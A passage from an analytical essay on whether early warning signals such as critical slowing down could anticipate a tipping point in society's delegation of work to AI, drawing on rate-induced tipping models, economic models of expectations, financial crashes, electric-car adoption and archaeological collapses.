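The simplest example of rate-induced tipping that Ashwin and colleagues give is

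dx/dt = (x + rt)² − μ

The driver is now rt, which grows at a constant speed r, while μ stays fixed. If the driver stopped at any moment, the system would have a stable equilibrium at x = −rt − √μ and an unstable one 2√μ above it. Its recovery rate would be 2√μ however far the driver had moved, so it would never be close to a fold.

While the driver moves, both equilibria slide downwards at speed r and the system trails behind. To see whether it keeps up, we can measure its position relative to the driver, y = x + rt. Then

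dy/dt = y² − (μ − r)

This equation has a stable equilibrium at y = −√(μ − r) only while r is below μ. The pull can move x downwards at a speed of at most μ, so x cannot follow an equilibrium that moves faster. For μ = 1, the equation gives these results.

| Speed of the driver r | Lag behind the stable equilibrium | Recovery rate while the driver moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 1.41 |
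| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | grows without limit | none |

At a speed of 1.1, a system that starts at its equilibrium runs away within about nine time units. A regulator that can revise only a limited number of rules a year might be in a similar position. It could keep up for years if AI changes at one pace, but lose track altogether if AI changes slightly faster.

The last column of the table gives some hope of a warning. Ritchie and Sieber point out that if the driver speeds up gradually, the system slowly approaches a fold in the moving coordinates. Recovery should then slow down as usual. For example, if the pace of AI progress rose gradually from 0.45 to 0.9, the recovery rate would fall from 1.48 to 0.63. But doubling the pace from 0.6 to 1.2 would take it past the critical rate, and if that happened quickly, there might be no time to notice the slower recovery.

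### Why the signal comes late

In a 2015 study, Ritchie and Sieber examined a driver that speeds up, moves a total distance of 3 and then stops. Without noise, the system tips if the middle 80% of that change takes less than about 1.1 time units, or roughly two recovery times. At that threshold, the driver's peak speed is three times the critical rate for steady movement. A system can therefore avoid tipping during a short burst of change at a speed that would tip it if sustained.

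They then made the driver slightly slower than this limit and added small shocks, and about 36% of runs tipped. When the driver was moving fastest, the autocorrelation had only just begun to rise, and the variance rose noticeably only afterwards. Tipping was most likely about 1.5 time units after the driver's fastest point. Ritchie and Sieber conclude that the two statistics can still give some warning.

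That warning would be difficult to use because it lasts about three recovery times, which is far too short to estimate an autocorrelation from a single history, and a single history is all a society has. Ritchie and Sieber could see the rise because they calculated the statistics across all possible runs at once.

The rise also does not show which runs will tip. Huang, Bathiany and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping*, simulated the same system and compared 60,000 runs that tipped with 60,000 that did not. Autocorrelation was indistinguishable between the groups, and variance rose in both, with a large overlap. Both statistics seem to reflect the driver pulling the system away from its equilibrium, which happens whether or not the system later recovers.

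### When one collapse sets off another

A slow driver can suddenly become a fast one if it acts through another system that tips. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) modelled a slow upstream system driving a downstream system that responds 20 times faster. They tried to predict tipping by estimating the downstream system's recovery rate and extrapolating its trend.

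The result depended on how the two systems were connected. If the upstream system's push on the downstream system grew with the upstream state, and the downstream system tipped afterwards, the predictions had some value. If the upstream system pushed only while it was itself tipping, the predictions were no better than guesses until that tipping began. The downstream system still tipped at an ordinary fold, but any warning could last only about as long as the upstream change.

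Suppose hospitals keep doctors to check AI because courts enforce promises of human oversight. Support for that legal rule could weaken over ten years and then collapse within one, after which hospitals could dismiss the doctors in a few weeks. Hospital records would look normal during those ten years and would give at most a year's warning. Watching the courts would be better, although in Bauer's model of such a rule, recovery hardly slows until shortly before the collapse.

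Extending a trend can also produce false alarms. In another of their simulations, the driver came close to the fold and then turned back. The recovery rate had fallen as expected, and extending the trend predicted a collapse that did not happen. A long pause in AI progress could similarly cause a false alarm about delegation.

### Can trained classifiers do better?

Software trained on many examples might find warning signs that variance and autocorrelation miss, because those two measures use only part of the information in a record. Huang and colleagues trained neural networks to tell simulated runs that would tip from runs that would not. The networks were 60% to 95% accurate at 100 to 10 time steps before tipping. They also worked fairly well on driver speeds absent from their training data, though in one of the three systems they needed examples from the other two.

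These results show that rate-induced tipping can leave detectable traces, but 60% accuracy is only a modest improvement on guessing, which would be right half the time. In the system that Ritchie and Sieber studied, 100 time steps are one time unit, or two recovery times. If the recovery time were ten weeks, even this weak warning would come only 20 weeks ahead.

Huang and colleagues also trained a separate network for each interval before tipping, which assumes the user already knows when tipping would occur. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) removes this assumption for simulations of the Atlantic currents in which all three causes of tipping act together. The method still relies on a large set of simulated runs.

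The main obstacle to training a classifier for delegation is the lack of data. Nobody has thousands of records of societies that did or did not lose their influence to AI. Researchers could train a classifier on simulations from the models of adoption and skill loss, but it would learn those models' assumptions. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that classifiers remain prone to false alarms on cases unlike their training examples, and real societies would be very unlike the simulated ones.

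Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues (2023), in *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces*, avoided the need for data about collapses by training a model only on behaviour before tipping. They predicted a tipping point wherever the model's forecasts began to break a known physical law. In a simulation of cloud cover, they predicted the tipping point nearly two and a half years ahead, with an error of 10 days. Delegation has no comparably reliable law to check forecasts against.

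In *Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models*, Rodal, Krumscheid and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a record's past a statistical model needs to describe its present. This measure responded to all three kinds of tipping in a simple model of the Atlantic currents. A response during an unstable period can help diagnose the instability, but it does not show that the measure would respond early enough for people to act.

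### Skills, laws and the pace of AI

Whether AI is a fast driver depends on what has to keep up with it. For small lags, Ashwin and colleagues give a simple rule:

lag = speed of the equilibrium × recovery time

A system tips if its lag exceeds some critical distance. A system that recovers quickly can keep up with a driver that would leave a slower system far behind.

AI progress appears to be accelerating. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems with access to internal data from the developer Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, November 2026). Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders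 cannot fully check the estimate.

For a rough comparison, let one step be the progress AI made in a year at the earlier pace. In Krakauer's fit, an unused cognitive skill halves in about 48 days, which gives an adjustment time of around ten weeks. In ten weeks, AI advances a fifth of a step at the earlier pace and two fifths at the doubled pace.

Laws take much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's oversight duties for uses such as hiring will apply only from December 2027. In that time, AI would advance nearly 7 steps at the earlier pace and 13 at the doubled pace. A hospital that wanted more radiologists would face a similar delay, because training one takes about ten years from the start of medical school.

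These figures do not measure recovery rates. Relearning a skill may take longer than losing it, and a legislature can act faster in an emergency. Still, the difference between skills and laws is large enough that it would remain even with substantial error.

AI may advance slowly enough for critical slowing down to appear in individual skill, at least at first. But in Frigerio and colleagues' model, the recovery time reaches a year when about 4% of people rely on AI. At the doubled pace, AI would advance two steps in that year, so the later, clearer part of the signal might never have time to develop.

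Judging by the comparison, laws, courts and the training of new professionals are more likely to undergo rate-induced tipping than to approach a fold slowly. These institutions would already be far from any equilibrium that suited the AI systems in use, so how quickly they recover from small disturbances would be a poor measure of the danger of tipping.

This conclusion holds only if there is a critical lag beyond which institutions cannot catch up. Such a lag might exist if a regulator that fell behind lost the staff who understood AI and so became even slower. If a late regulator can always catch up, there is a long delay but no tipping point. Another limitation is that METR measured progress inside one company, whereas delegation depends on what hospitals and ministries buy. If they replace their systems only every few years, the average pace of change may be lower, but each change will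 be larger.

Warning of tipping caused by a fast-changing driver also requires a forecast of the driver. Du Plessis and colleagues explain that whether a rapidly pushed system tips depends on what the driver does next, so the system's current state and trend are not enough to predict it. Warning of rate-induced tipping in delegation would therefore require predicting the pace of AI progress.

### Releases and rule changes as large shocks

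The formulas assume small shocks, but the release of a much better AI model is often a large one. Most releases push towards more delegation, so their effects don't average out as those of good and bad weather might. An announcement can also change expectations overnight, before anyone has used the new model.

Suppose the driver in the rate-induced example, with μ = 1, moves by 3 in a single step instead of gradually. The unstable equilibrium starts only 2 away from the system, so it moves past the system before the system can respond, and the system tips. *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a ball in a valley when the landscape suddenly shifts and leaves the ball beyond the next hilltop. The earlier record would give no warning, because the valley had the same shape throughout.

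Policy can change just as suddenly. A company that had hired reviewers to meet the AI Act's original deadline could have dismissed them within days of the last-minute postponement. How it had recovered from earlier software failures would not have helped predict whether it would rehire them in 2027.

*Lag-Induced Critical Transitions to Extinction in Replicating Systems* (Turner, Crespo and colleagues, 2026) lists such shock-induced tipping among the kinds that researchers have added to the original three. The paper proposes another, in which a delay alone causes the collapse. In its model of a virus, the population dies out if the enzyme that copies the virus becomes available too late, even though the mutation rate and fitness are unchanged. By analogy, a hospital might fail to return to human work after an AI failure only because replacement staff take too long to train.

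Reversing delegation suddenly is also risky. Ritchie and colleagues show that when a system is close to a fold, pulling the driver back too quickly can tip it into the state people wanted to avoid. If a government suddenly banned AI from reading scans, hospitals with few practised doctors could build up such a backlog that the government had to lift the ban and allow more AI than before. A phased withdrawal would give doctors time to regain their skills, but hospitals would stay close to the fold for longer, and a chance shock could still tip them during that time.

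## Do people who look ahead remove the warning?

Lakes and yeast react to present conditions, but people also act on what they expect, which often includes what they think others will do. A translation agency may buy an AI system while human translators still serve its clients better, because it believes its rivals will soon switch and translators will become hard to find. If enough agencies act on this belief, it comes true. Delegation could then jump because beliefs changed, even if the forces that held it in place had not weakened beforehand.

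### When beliefs select the outcome

Krugman (1989), in *History vs. Expectations*, asked when an economy's past decides where it ends up and when expectations do. In his model, which he published in final form in 1991, workers choose between two industries, one of which becomes more productive as it grows. The same equations can describe firms choosing whether to use AI. Let x be the share of firms that use it and x* the share at which using it just breaks even:

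current gain from using AI = β(x − x*)

Here β is the strength of the feedback, meaning how much each firm's gain depends on what the others do. Granovetter's rioters look only at how many people are rioting now. Krugman's workers face a cost of moving that rises with the speed at which everyone moves, so they have to consider whether the move will pay off over many years. Let q be the value today of all the future gains from having switched to AI, discounted at an interest rate r. Then

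dx/dt = γq

dq/dt = rq − β(x − x*)

Firms switch to AI when q is positive and away from it when q is negative. They switch faster when γ is high, meaning that switching is cheap. In the long run, either every firm uses AI or none does.

If firms looked only at current gains, AI would spread whenever x was above x* and retreat whenever it was below. If firms look ahead, this holds only when r² is at least 4βγ. When r² is smaller, the economy can go either way from within a range around x* that Krugman calls the overlap. The results below come from solving his equations with x* = 50%, β = 1 and r = 10% a year, the values in his own example.

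| Ease of switching γ | AI use from which both outcomes are possible | Time from the bottom of this range to full use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | none | – |
| 0.005 | 47% to 53% | 47 years |
| 0.01 | 35% to 65% | 24 years |
| 0.02 | 16% to 84% | 15 years |
| 0.03 | 1% to 99% | 11 years |

Suppose γ = 0.01 and 40% of firms use AI. At that level, AI costs them more than it brings in. If firms expect the others to give it up, they give it up too. If they expect every firm to adopt it, they adopt it because the later gains outweigh the early losses, and the expectation comes true. If only 20% of firms use AI, the early losses are too large, and AI use can only decline.

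Impatience shrinks the overlap, because firms that discount the future heavily care little about what others will do later. At an interest rate of 20%, the overlap for γ = 0.01 disappears. Costly switching also shrinks the overlap, because it makes everybody move slowly. Current conditions then last a long time whatever people believe, so firms may as well respond to them.

### A jump with no loss of stability

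Inside the overlap, a change of belief can reverse the economy's direction while β, γ, r and x* stay the same. A record of AI use up to that day would show no sign of the coming reversal, because nothing changes before beliefs do. Krugman also describes a standstill that ends at random. Firms could leave their use of AI unchanged for years, even though one choice currently pays better, because each expects everyone to start moving toward the other choice at some unknown date. He finds most stories of this kind silly, but the model doesn't exclude them.

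Some slowing could still come before firms shift to AI if AI gradually gets better or cheaper, which lowers x*. Suppose that no firm uses AI and a free trial briefly persuades a few to try it. With γ = 0.01, use falls back at about 5 percentage points a year when x* is 50%, and this speed shrinks in proportion to x*. Firms without foresight would stay in the state without AI until x* reached zero, when use would no longer fall back at all. With foresight, a change of belief can end that state once x* is below about 23%. Use still falls back at 2.3 points a year at that point, so an observer would have seen the speed drop by only about half. With γ = 0.03, a change of belief can end the state without AI as soon as x* drops below about 50%.

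Bank runs are the classic case of a jump in beliefs. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed how a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to. Suppose 100 people each deposit $1, and the bank invests the money in a project that pays $1.50 per dollar if held to the end but only $1 if sold early. The bank promises $1.10 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 20 customers who need cash withdraw early, the bank pays out $22, the remaining $78 grows to $117, and the 80 who waited get about $1.46 each. If everyone rushes to withdraw, the bank runs out of money after 90 customers, and anyone who waited gets nothing.

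Each depositor in a bank does best by withdrawing only if the others do. A run can therefore start when the bank's assets are the same as the day before, and daily withdrawals may have fluctuated no more than usual. Deposit insurance prevents such runs by removing the reason to fear other people's withdrawals. A credible promise to keep training human translators might similarly stop people from delegating translation to AI just because they expect others to, and it would work without any warning signal.

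The economist Timur Kuran described another way for a jump to stay hidden. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he argued that people under repressive governments hide what they think and join a protest only once enough others have. Private discontent can grow for years while public life looks calm, until a small protest sets off a revolution. In a survey of East Germans a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76% said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

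In principle, small protests should take longer to die down as a revolution approaches, but fear prevents most of the protests that would reveal this. Likewise, a hospital's doctors might all publicly defend having humans read scans, while many privately think it pointless and are waiting for someone else to say so. The hospital's records would look steady, and a staff survey would reveal the doubts only if the doctors answered honestly.

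### Private information can restore a threshold

If beliefs can change for no reason, nobody can predict the jump. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 1998 that this unpredictability can depend on the unrealistic assumption that everyone has exactly the same information. They studied traders who bet against a currency that a government is trying to hold at a fixed rate.

In a simple model of a currency attack, the attack succeeds if the share of traders who join it exceeds the strength of the government's position, a number between 0 and 1. Joining costs 0.4, and success pays 1. If all traders know the strength exactly, either a successful attack or no attack is possible at any strength between 0 and 1. If instead each trader has a slightly different private estimate, a trader on the borderline between joining and staying out cannot tell whether most others have higher or lower estimates,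 so she regards every share of attackers as equally likely. At a strength of 0.6, she sees a 40% chance that more than 60% will join, so her expected payoff of 0.4 equals her cost. The currency therefore falls if the strength is below 0.6 and holds if it is above.

*Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings* (Frankel and Pauzner, 2000) reaches a similar result without private information. In its model, people choose between manufacturing and cottage production, and get chances to switch at random times. Manufacturing needs more oil, and the price of oil also moves at random. Suppose that at $1,000 a barrel, cottage production is better whatever others do. At $999, the price may well pass $1,000 before a person's next chance to switch, and others would then move to cottage production, so she chooses it now. Knowing this, people choose it at $998 too, and so on down. The same reasoning applies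 to manufacturing, starting from a very low price and working up.

The two chains of reasoning meet at a single rule that everyone follows. In the illustration, people always choose cottage production when the price of oil is above $50 and manufacturing when it is below $10. Between those prices, the choice depends on how many people currently work in each. If the price of AI took the place of the price of oil, firms would switch at a definite point, and rumours with no bearing on profits could not change their choice.

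This restores the threshold but not the slowing. Suppose firms can reconsider their AI contracts once a year on average, and the price is still high enough that each drops AI when its turn comes. A brief rise in AI use then fades at a rate of 1 per year, whether the price is far above the switching point or just above it. Once the price falls below that point, firms start adopting AI instead. An observer would learn more from the price than from fluctuations in AI use, but would also need to know where the switching point lies. Frankel and Pauzner can calculate it only when the shocks or the delays are very small.

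### Stock markets before a crash

Financial markets are a hard test of the method, because traders make their living by anticipating one another. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* (2016), Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues examined five stock indices in the United States, Germany and Britain before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. Only the Dow Jones record covered all four crashes. For each crash, they used about 1,000 trading days of data ending at the market's peak, which came at least a month before the crash. They removed the slow trend, then computed the statistics in a sliding window of 500 days.

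Autocorrelation showed little or no trend. Variance rose strongly before all four Dow crashes and before crashes in the other markets, though with less statistical support in some of them. Guttal and colleagues concluded that the markets had not been approaching a fold, and that shocks had probably grown stronger until they pushed prices out of a still-stable state, which is called noise-induced tipping.

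They also simulated a market in which traders copy one another's optimism or pessimism. Prices crashed abruptly, yet across 5,000 runs none of the statistics rose consistently before the crashes. This is their closest result to a world in which firms adopt AI because other firms do.

Rising variance might still warn of stronger shocks. In 115 years of Dow data, Guttal and colleagues found 16 episodes in which it rose very steadily. Nine came before major or minor crises, and seven were false alarms. Even this record overstates how useful the warnings were, because one of the nine had ended more than two years before the 1929 crash, and another had begun more than four years before the crash of 2000. Someone who sold all their shares at the first sign would have missed most of the boom.

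Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, tested six financial series before four crises: Black Monday in 1987, the 1997 Asian crisis, the 2000 dot-com crash and the 2008 crisis. They used the last 200 or 500 trading days, with windows half as long. For each test, they reshuffled daily price changes into 1,000 artificial series to see how often chance alone would produce a similar trend.

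Autocorrelation rose significantly in only one of the twelve tests, which used the 200 days before Black Monday. A rise that strong had a 4.5% probability of occurring by chance. With 500 days of data from the same market, autocorrelation fell. If the twelve tests were independent, chance would produce at least one significant rise about 46% of the time. *Tipping points in coupled human–environment system models* (Farahbakhsh, Bauch and Anand, 2024) lists Black Monday among the events that researchers have successfully predicted from past data, which seems to overstate the evidence.

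The evidence for rising variance was weaker here too. No rise was significant at the usual 5% level, although two came close. Diks and colleagues attributed the difference from the earlier findings to the choice of crises, shorter windows and other details of the method. *Critical slowing down associated with critical transition and risk of collapse* (Tu, D'Odorico and Suweis, 2020) again found a rising standard deviation in cryptocurrencies, but no signal in the autocorrelation, which stayed high.

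We should expect high autocorrelation in prices at all times. If traders could see that a share was recovering predictably from a shock, they would buy it at once, and the recovery would be over. Prices therefore follow something close to a random walk, in which each price is the last one plus an unpredictable change. Diks and colleagues point out that this does not fit an equilibrium that gradually loses its stability. The negative results are therefore weak evidence about hospitals or ministries, where nobody profits within seconds from a predictable recovery. They are better evidence against looking for the signal in anything that traders price, such as the shares of AI companies or of the firms they may replace.

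### People who respond to the danger

People can also hide a signal by dealing with the problem. In the 19th century, food shortages and floods made the Swiss worry about their forests, and local rules and a federal law followed. Forest cover has since doubled. Farahbakhsh and colleagues reviewed models in which people respond this way to the condition of their environment. Warning signals in the environmental data are weaker in these models than in models of the environment without people, probably because people step in as the resource becomes scarce, which dampens its fluctuations.

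Suppose that in the hospital example, the natural recovery rate of the AI share falls from 0.5 to 0.1 per week. Without a manager, the variance would rise fivefold and the weekly autocorrelation would rise from 0.61 to 0.90. With a manager who corrects every deviation at a rate of 0.4 per week, the total recovery rate would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, so the variance would rise only 1.8-fold and the autocorrelation would rise from 0.41 to 0.61. If the hospital then cut the manager's job, the recovery rate would immediately drop to 0.1.

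One model in the review, by Bauch and colleagues (2016), represents old-growth forests in Oregon and the people who decide whether to protect them. Human responses muted the signal and also made it ambiguous, because the same signal could come before a collapse of both the forest and support for conservation, or before an era in which conservation prevailed. People also became complacent when the forest seemed safe and acted quickly when it was in danger, which could keep the forest permanently near its threshold. A government that tightened AI rules after each scandal and relaxed them afterwards might produce a similar record, in which recovery is always slow and shows no trend.

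The review also contains more hopeful evidence from a few studies that compared data on the environment with data on people, such as the share who favour conservation or the profits of those who harvest the resource. Only the data on people gave a reliable warning. Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest that signals may be strongest in whatever the driver affects most directly. This evidence comes from a small number of models, so it supports keeping records of how people respond to delegation, but not yet relying on those records for a warning.

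### What happens once a warning is public

A forecast about delegation could change how much people delegate. Suppose a research institute announces that translation agencies are recovering more slowly from each AI outage and that the trade will tip within three years. If students and agencies believe this and turn away from human translation, the trade tips sooner. Diks and colleagues, who call the members of markets "atoms that can think", raise the possibility that a warning could set off the market panic it predicts.

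In Krugman's model, a forecast can be self-fulfilling only inside the overlap. In the example with γ = 0.01, a prediction of full adoption could bring it about in a trade where 40% of firms use AI, but not in one where 20% do.

The announcement could also prevent what it predicts. A government might respond by paying for translators' training or by reserving court translation for people, and the trade would then survive. Anyone who later checked the forecast against events would count it as a false alarm, even though it had helped save the trade. Self-fulfilling warnings would count as successes, so it would be harder to learn from experience how far to trust the method.

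Which effect is stronger depends largely on who acts first. An agency that fears being the last to adopt AI can respond to a warning within weeks and add to the problem, while public measures that would help usually take longer. There is a case for first warning those who can prevent the jump, as bank supervisors often do with a troubled bank, though secrecy has an obvious drawback when the subject is people's influence over their own society.

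### How inertia could bring the signal back

Most decisions about delegation are slower to change than share trades. Firms sign software contracts for several years, hospitals need time to retrain staff, and many managers copy what worked last year instead of calculating what their rivals will do next. In Krugman's terms, these conditions correspond to a low γ, a high r or no foresight. In his example, if γ is 0.0025 or less, history determines the outcome at every level of AI use, and a change of belief cannot move the economy.

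However, whether recovery slows near the threshold depends on the kind of inertia. In Frankel and Pauzner's model, people wait for a chance to switch and then always take the better option, so the recovery rate depends only on how often chances come. Long contracts alone would therefore make recovery slow, but no slower near the threshold. In Krugman's model, firms switch faster when they have more to gain. The return to human work therefore slows as the gain from it shrinks, which is the warning sign an observer needs. Retraining and hiring costs probably act more like the inertia in Krugman's model, because a firm will rush such changes only if they are worth a lot.

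Housing provides some evidence that slower markets behave differently. Buying a house takes months, and owners rarely sell because of one week's news. According to Diks and colleagues, Tan and Cheong (2014) found strong signs of critical slowing down in the US housing market around the subprime crisis, whereas the stock market showed none before the 2008 crash. Guttal and colleagues question whether such a result from housing data would hold with other choices of window and smoothing.

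Inertia also makes the warning slow to observe. At γ = 0.0025 and x* = 50%, AI use in Krugman's example falls back by only about 1.25 points a year, so a temporary rise of 5 points takes roughly four years to disappear. Observing a further slowdown in that recovery would take decades, and AI would have to improve slowly enough for the recoveries to be comparable.

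## What happened when the method was tried on past social changes?

Cars, like houses, are expensive and slow to buy, so the car market may keep more of the signal than the stock market does. The shift from petrol and diesel cars to electric ones is also the tested case that most resembles delegation to AI. In both, a new technology gets cheaper and better and gradually replaces an established way of doing things.

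### Car sales before the electric surge

Global Tipping Points' *Predicting tipping points* (2023) describes two ways to measure how resilient a society's current state is. Researchers can time how long the society takes to return to that state after a few shocks with known dates, such as fuel shortages. If they have a record covering many years, they can also look for a rise in autocorrelation as the pressure on the society slowly changes.

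To illustrate the first approach, Global Tipping Points looked at car sales after the financial crisis of 2008. Sales recovered faster in Denmark than in the United States, which suggests that the Danish market was more resilient. In Greece they did not recover, and the report infers that the Greek market had very little resilience before the crisis. This reasoning is close to circular, because the only evidence of low resilience is the collapse. Greek incomes also stayed low for years, so sales would have settled at a lower level even if the market had only one equilibrium. German and American subsidies for car buyers also complicate the comparison. Total car sales show how a market responds to a recession but not how close it is to switching to electric cars.

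Global Tipping Points' *Resilience change prior to the EV transition tipping point* (2023) looked for rising autocorrelation and variance, two signs of critical slowing down, in the market share of combustion cars from January 2009 to December 2019. Sales of electric cars and plug-in hybrids surged in 2020 in Britain, France, Germany and China, but not in the United States. Before the surge, both statistics rose in Britain, France and China, while the change in autocorrelation was unconvincing in Germany. Neither rose in the United States.

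The American record makes this one of the few tests with a comparison case, but one case isn't enough to show how common false alarms are. The surge in Europe may also have had an outside cause. In 2020 the European Union began applying a much stricter limit on the average emissions of new cars, which gave manufacturers a sudden reason to sell electric ones. If that rule caused the surge, the market may not have been near a fold.

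### Five surges of interest in electric cars

In *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025) applied both approaches to adverts on Auto Trader, Britain's largest car-selling website. Their data give the daily share of advert views that went to electric cars from the start of 2018 to July 2023. About 94% of the adverts were for second-hand cars. The mathematics is the same as for early warning signals, but they call the statistics "opportunity" signals because they see the switch to electric cars as desirable.

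Interest in electric cars surged five times. The first two surges, in February and November 2020, followed government announcements of a future ban on new petrol cars. The third came with a fuel shortage in September 2021, and the last two with jumps in fuel prices in March and June 2022. Boulton and colleagues counted the days until each surge had lost three quarters of its height. This return time grew more than sixfold between the second surge and the fifth.

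But the shocks differed. A ban ten years away may be news for a few days, while drivers notice expensive petrol every time they fill up. Interest may have faded more slowly in 2022 because the cause lasted longer, not because the pull back to petrol cars had weakened. Boulton and colleagues argue that they control for such differences by measuring each return relative to the size of its surge, but this corrects for the size of a shock and not its duration. They also acknowledge that they cannot say whether a trend over five events is statistically significant.

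For the long-run test, they removed a smooth trend and computed autocorrelation and variance in a sliding two-year window. They measured the rise of each statistic with Kendall's τ (tau), which is 1 if a series always rises and −1 if it always falls. Tau was 0.76 for autocorrelation and 0.89 for variance. When they shuffled the daily fluctuations 10,000 times, 1.6% of the shuffled series showed a stronger rise in autocorrelation, and fewer than 0.1% showed a stronger rise in variance.

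These figures probably overstate the evidence. Fewer than three separate two-year windows fit in five and a half years, so the 1,286 overlapping windows contain much less information than 1,286 independent ones would. The earliest windows include none of the surges, while a window ending in late June 2022 includes four. In the published reviews of Boulton and colleagues, the referee Lennart Baumgärtner warned that one surge affects every window that contains it. He also doubted that shuffling was a strict enough test, since it destroys the record's normal autocorrelation. The researchers replied that they had designed the test to do this, and that both statistics still rose when they used a smoothing curve that removed more of the surges.

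Boulton and colleagues also divided the adverts by price. Interest in electric cars costing £10,000 to £20,000 took off from December 2022, after autocorrelation had climbed close to 1. But most of the trends for separate price bands were not significant, and falling prices are a simpler explanation for the increased interest. From March 2023, many electric cars came off three-year leases and second-hand prices fell sharply. Buyers would have responded to lower prices whether or not there was a tipping point.

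The first version of the study appeared in October 2023, so we can see what has happened since. Electric cars made up 1.7% of British used-car sales in 2023 and 2.5% in 2024, according to motor trade body figures quoted in char.gy's *Second-Hand, In Demand?*. A dealer cited in Broker News' *Used electric car market at tipping point* (2026) reported growth of 45% over the following year and 32% in the first quarter of 2026. In a market of constant size, that would leave electric cars below 5% of sales in early 2026. This fast growth fits the early part of a smooth S-shaped curve as well as it fits the approach to a jump.

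### What a test on horses or steam would need

Older substitutions would make useful tests because we know how they ended. Boulton and colleagues mention the replacement of horse-drawn carriages by petrol cars, which took about a decade in the early 20th century after some 20 years of competition between technologies. Yearly counts over those 20 years would give only 20 readings, so researchers would need weekly or monthly counts of work that both horses and motor vehicles did, such as deliveries in one city. They would also need the dates of shocks such as fodder shortages, and similar counts from cities that switched much later.

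Factory power would be harder to study because American manufacturing censuses came only every five or ten years while electric motors were replacing steam engines. Grid operators have hourly data on the move from coal to renewables, but wind farm output varies with the weather, and researchers would have to remove this effect first. In each case, they would also need independent evidence that the old and new technologies could both have been stable at the same prices.

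### Stone Age farmers and Pueblo builders

Archaeological records cover completed collapses. *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse* (Downey, Haas and Shennan, 2016) estimated the size of early farming populations from radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. Autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse in seven of nine regions.

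The population around what is now Paris grew for more than 1,200 years and then fell suddenly about 6,225 years ago, according to IFLScience's *Warning signs detected for collapse of ancient populations*. Warning signs appeared there about 6,800 and 6,300 years ago. The second came about 75 years before the fall, which is less than the margin of error on many radiocarbon dates. A researcher quoted in EARTH Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe* points out that errors in converting radiocarbon measurements to calendar years can also create false peaks and troughs. Downey and colleagues simulated such errors and judged them unlikely to explain the warning signs.

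Tree rings give much better dates. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, counted the trees that builders in the American Southwest felled each year between about 500 and 1300 CE. Construction boomed and collapsed several times, and people changed their architecture, pottery and settlements after most of the collapses. The researchers picked the start of each collapse by eye, cut the record there and removed a smooth trend. They used a 60-year window for most periods and a 20-year window for the two shortest.

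Both statistics rose before four of the five collapses. Based on a comparison with 1,000 artificial series for each period, the probability of getting the rises in autocorrelation by chance was about 0.4%. Poor harvests alone do not explain the collapses, since equally poor harvests had passed without a collapse. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that shortages, inequality and violence slowly weakened people's attachment to the existing order, so that unrest took longer to die down.

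However, variance and autocorrelation can both rise without any slowing when a count grows, and construction was growing in the periods the researchers tested. Suppose building activity varies by 30% around its average and its autocorrelation is always 0.6. The number of trees that archaeologists find also varies by chance. At an average of 5 trees a year, this chance variation hides most of the pattern, and the count's autocorrelation is only 0.19. At 50 trees a year, it is 0.49, and the variance is also far larger. Researchers would have to rule out this effect before interpreting such trends as a loss of resilience, and it could affect any record of growing AI use.

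The fifth collapse ended in the late 1200s, when the whole farming population left the Four Corners area. Autocorrelation and variance were erratic beforehand, and the climate worsened severely as the population left. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the collapse largely to outside causes, though they note that the record for this period is short.

*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) did report a signal before the same departure. The study covered over 2,500 dwellings at Mesa Verde, in the area that people abandoned, and at Zuni. The people of Zuni stayed, but within a generation they moved from scattered houses into planned towns with up to 1,500 rooms. The dating was too coarse to measure autocorrelation, so the researchers measured how much settlements differed from one another in each period.

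Differences in settlement size grew in both the Mesa Verde and Zuni regions. Differences in the size of public buildings, which the researchers used as a sign of instability in religious and political institutions, grew only at Mesa Verde. Settlement size alone would have given a false alarm of collapse at Zuni. Whether there was a warning before people left Mesa Verde depends on whether we look at the pace of building or at the institutions.

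### Tweets about vaccines and holidays

*Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior* (Pananos, Nyhan and colleagues, 2017) used machine learning to sort tweets about the measles vaccine by attitude, and added data on Google searches. Physics Today's *Vaccination behavior as a critical phenomenon* reports that both sources showed slowing down as vaccination declined in the several years before a measles outbreak began at Disneyland in California in 2014. After the outbreak, vaccination rose and the signal weakened, even before California tightened its vaccination rules.

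This reversal is encouraging, because a statistic that merely drifted upwards would not have fallen when the danger receded. But the tipping point in the researchers' model leads to widespread refusal of the vaccine, which did not happen, so the outbreak was not the tipping point. We can't tell from the record whether the outbreak frightened people back from the threshold or there was no threshold nearby.

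Later work casts doubt on the two statistics. *Forecasting infectious disease outbreak risks from vaccine sentiments on social media* (He and Bauch, 2025), whose second author also worked on the 2017 study, states that variance and autocorrelation often perform poorly on noisy data and may fail in practice. Its classifiers, trained on simulated outbreaks, did better than the two statistics on simulated data and gave clearer results on real posts. *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment*, a modelling study from 2026, found that both statistics did no better than chance at predicting the emergence of a disease from simulated social-media activity.

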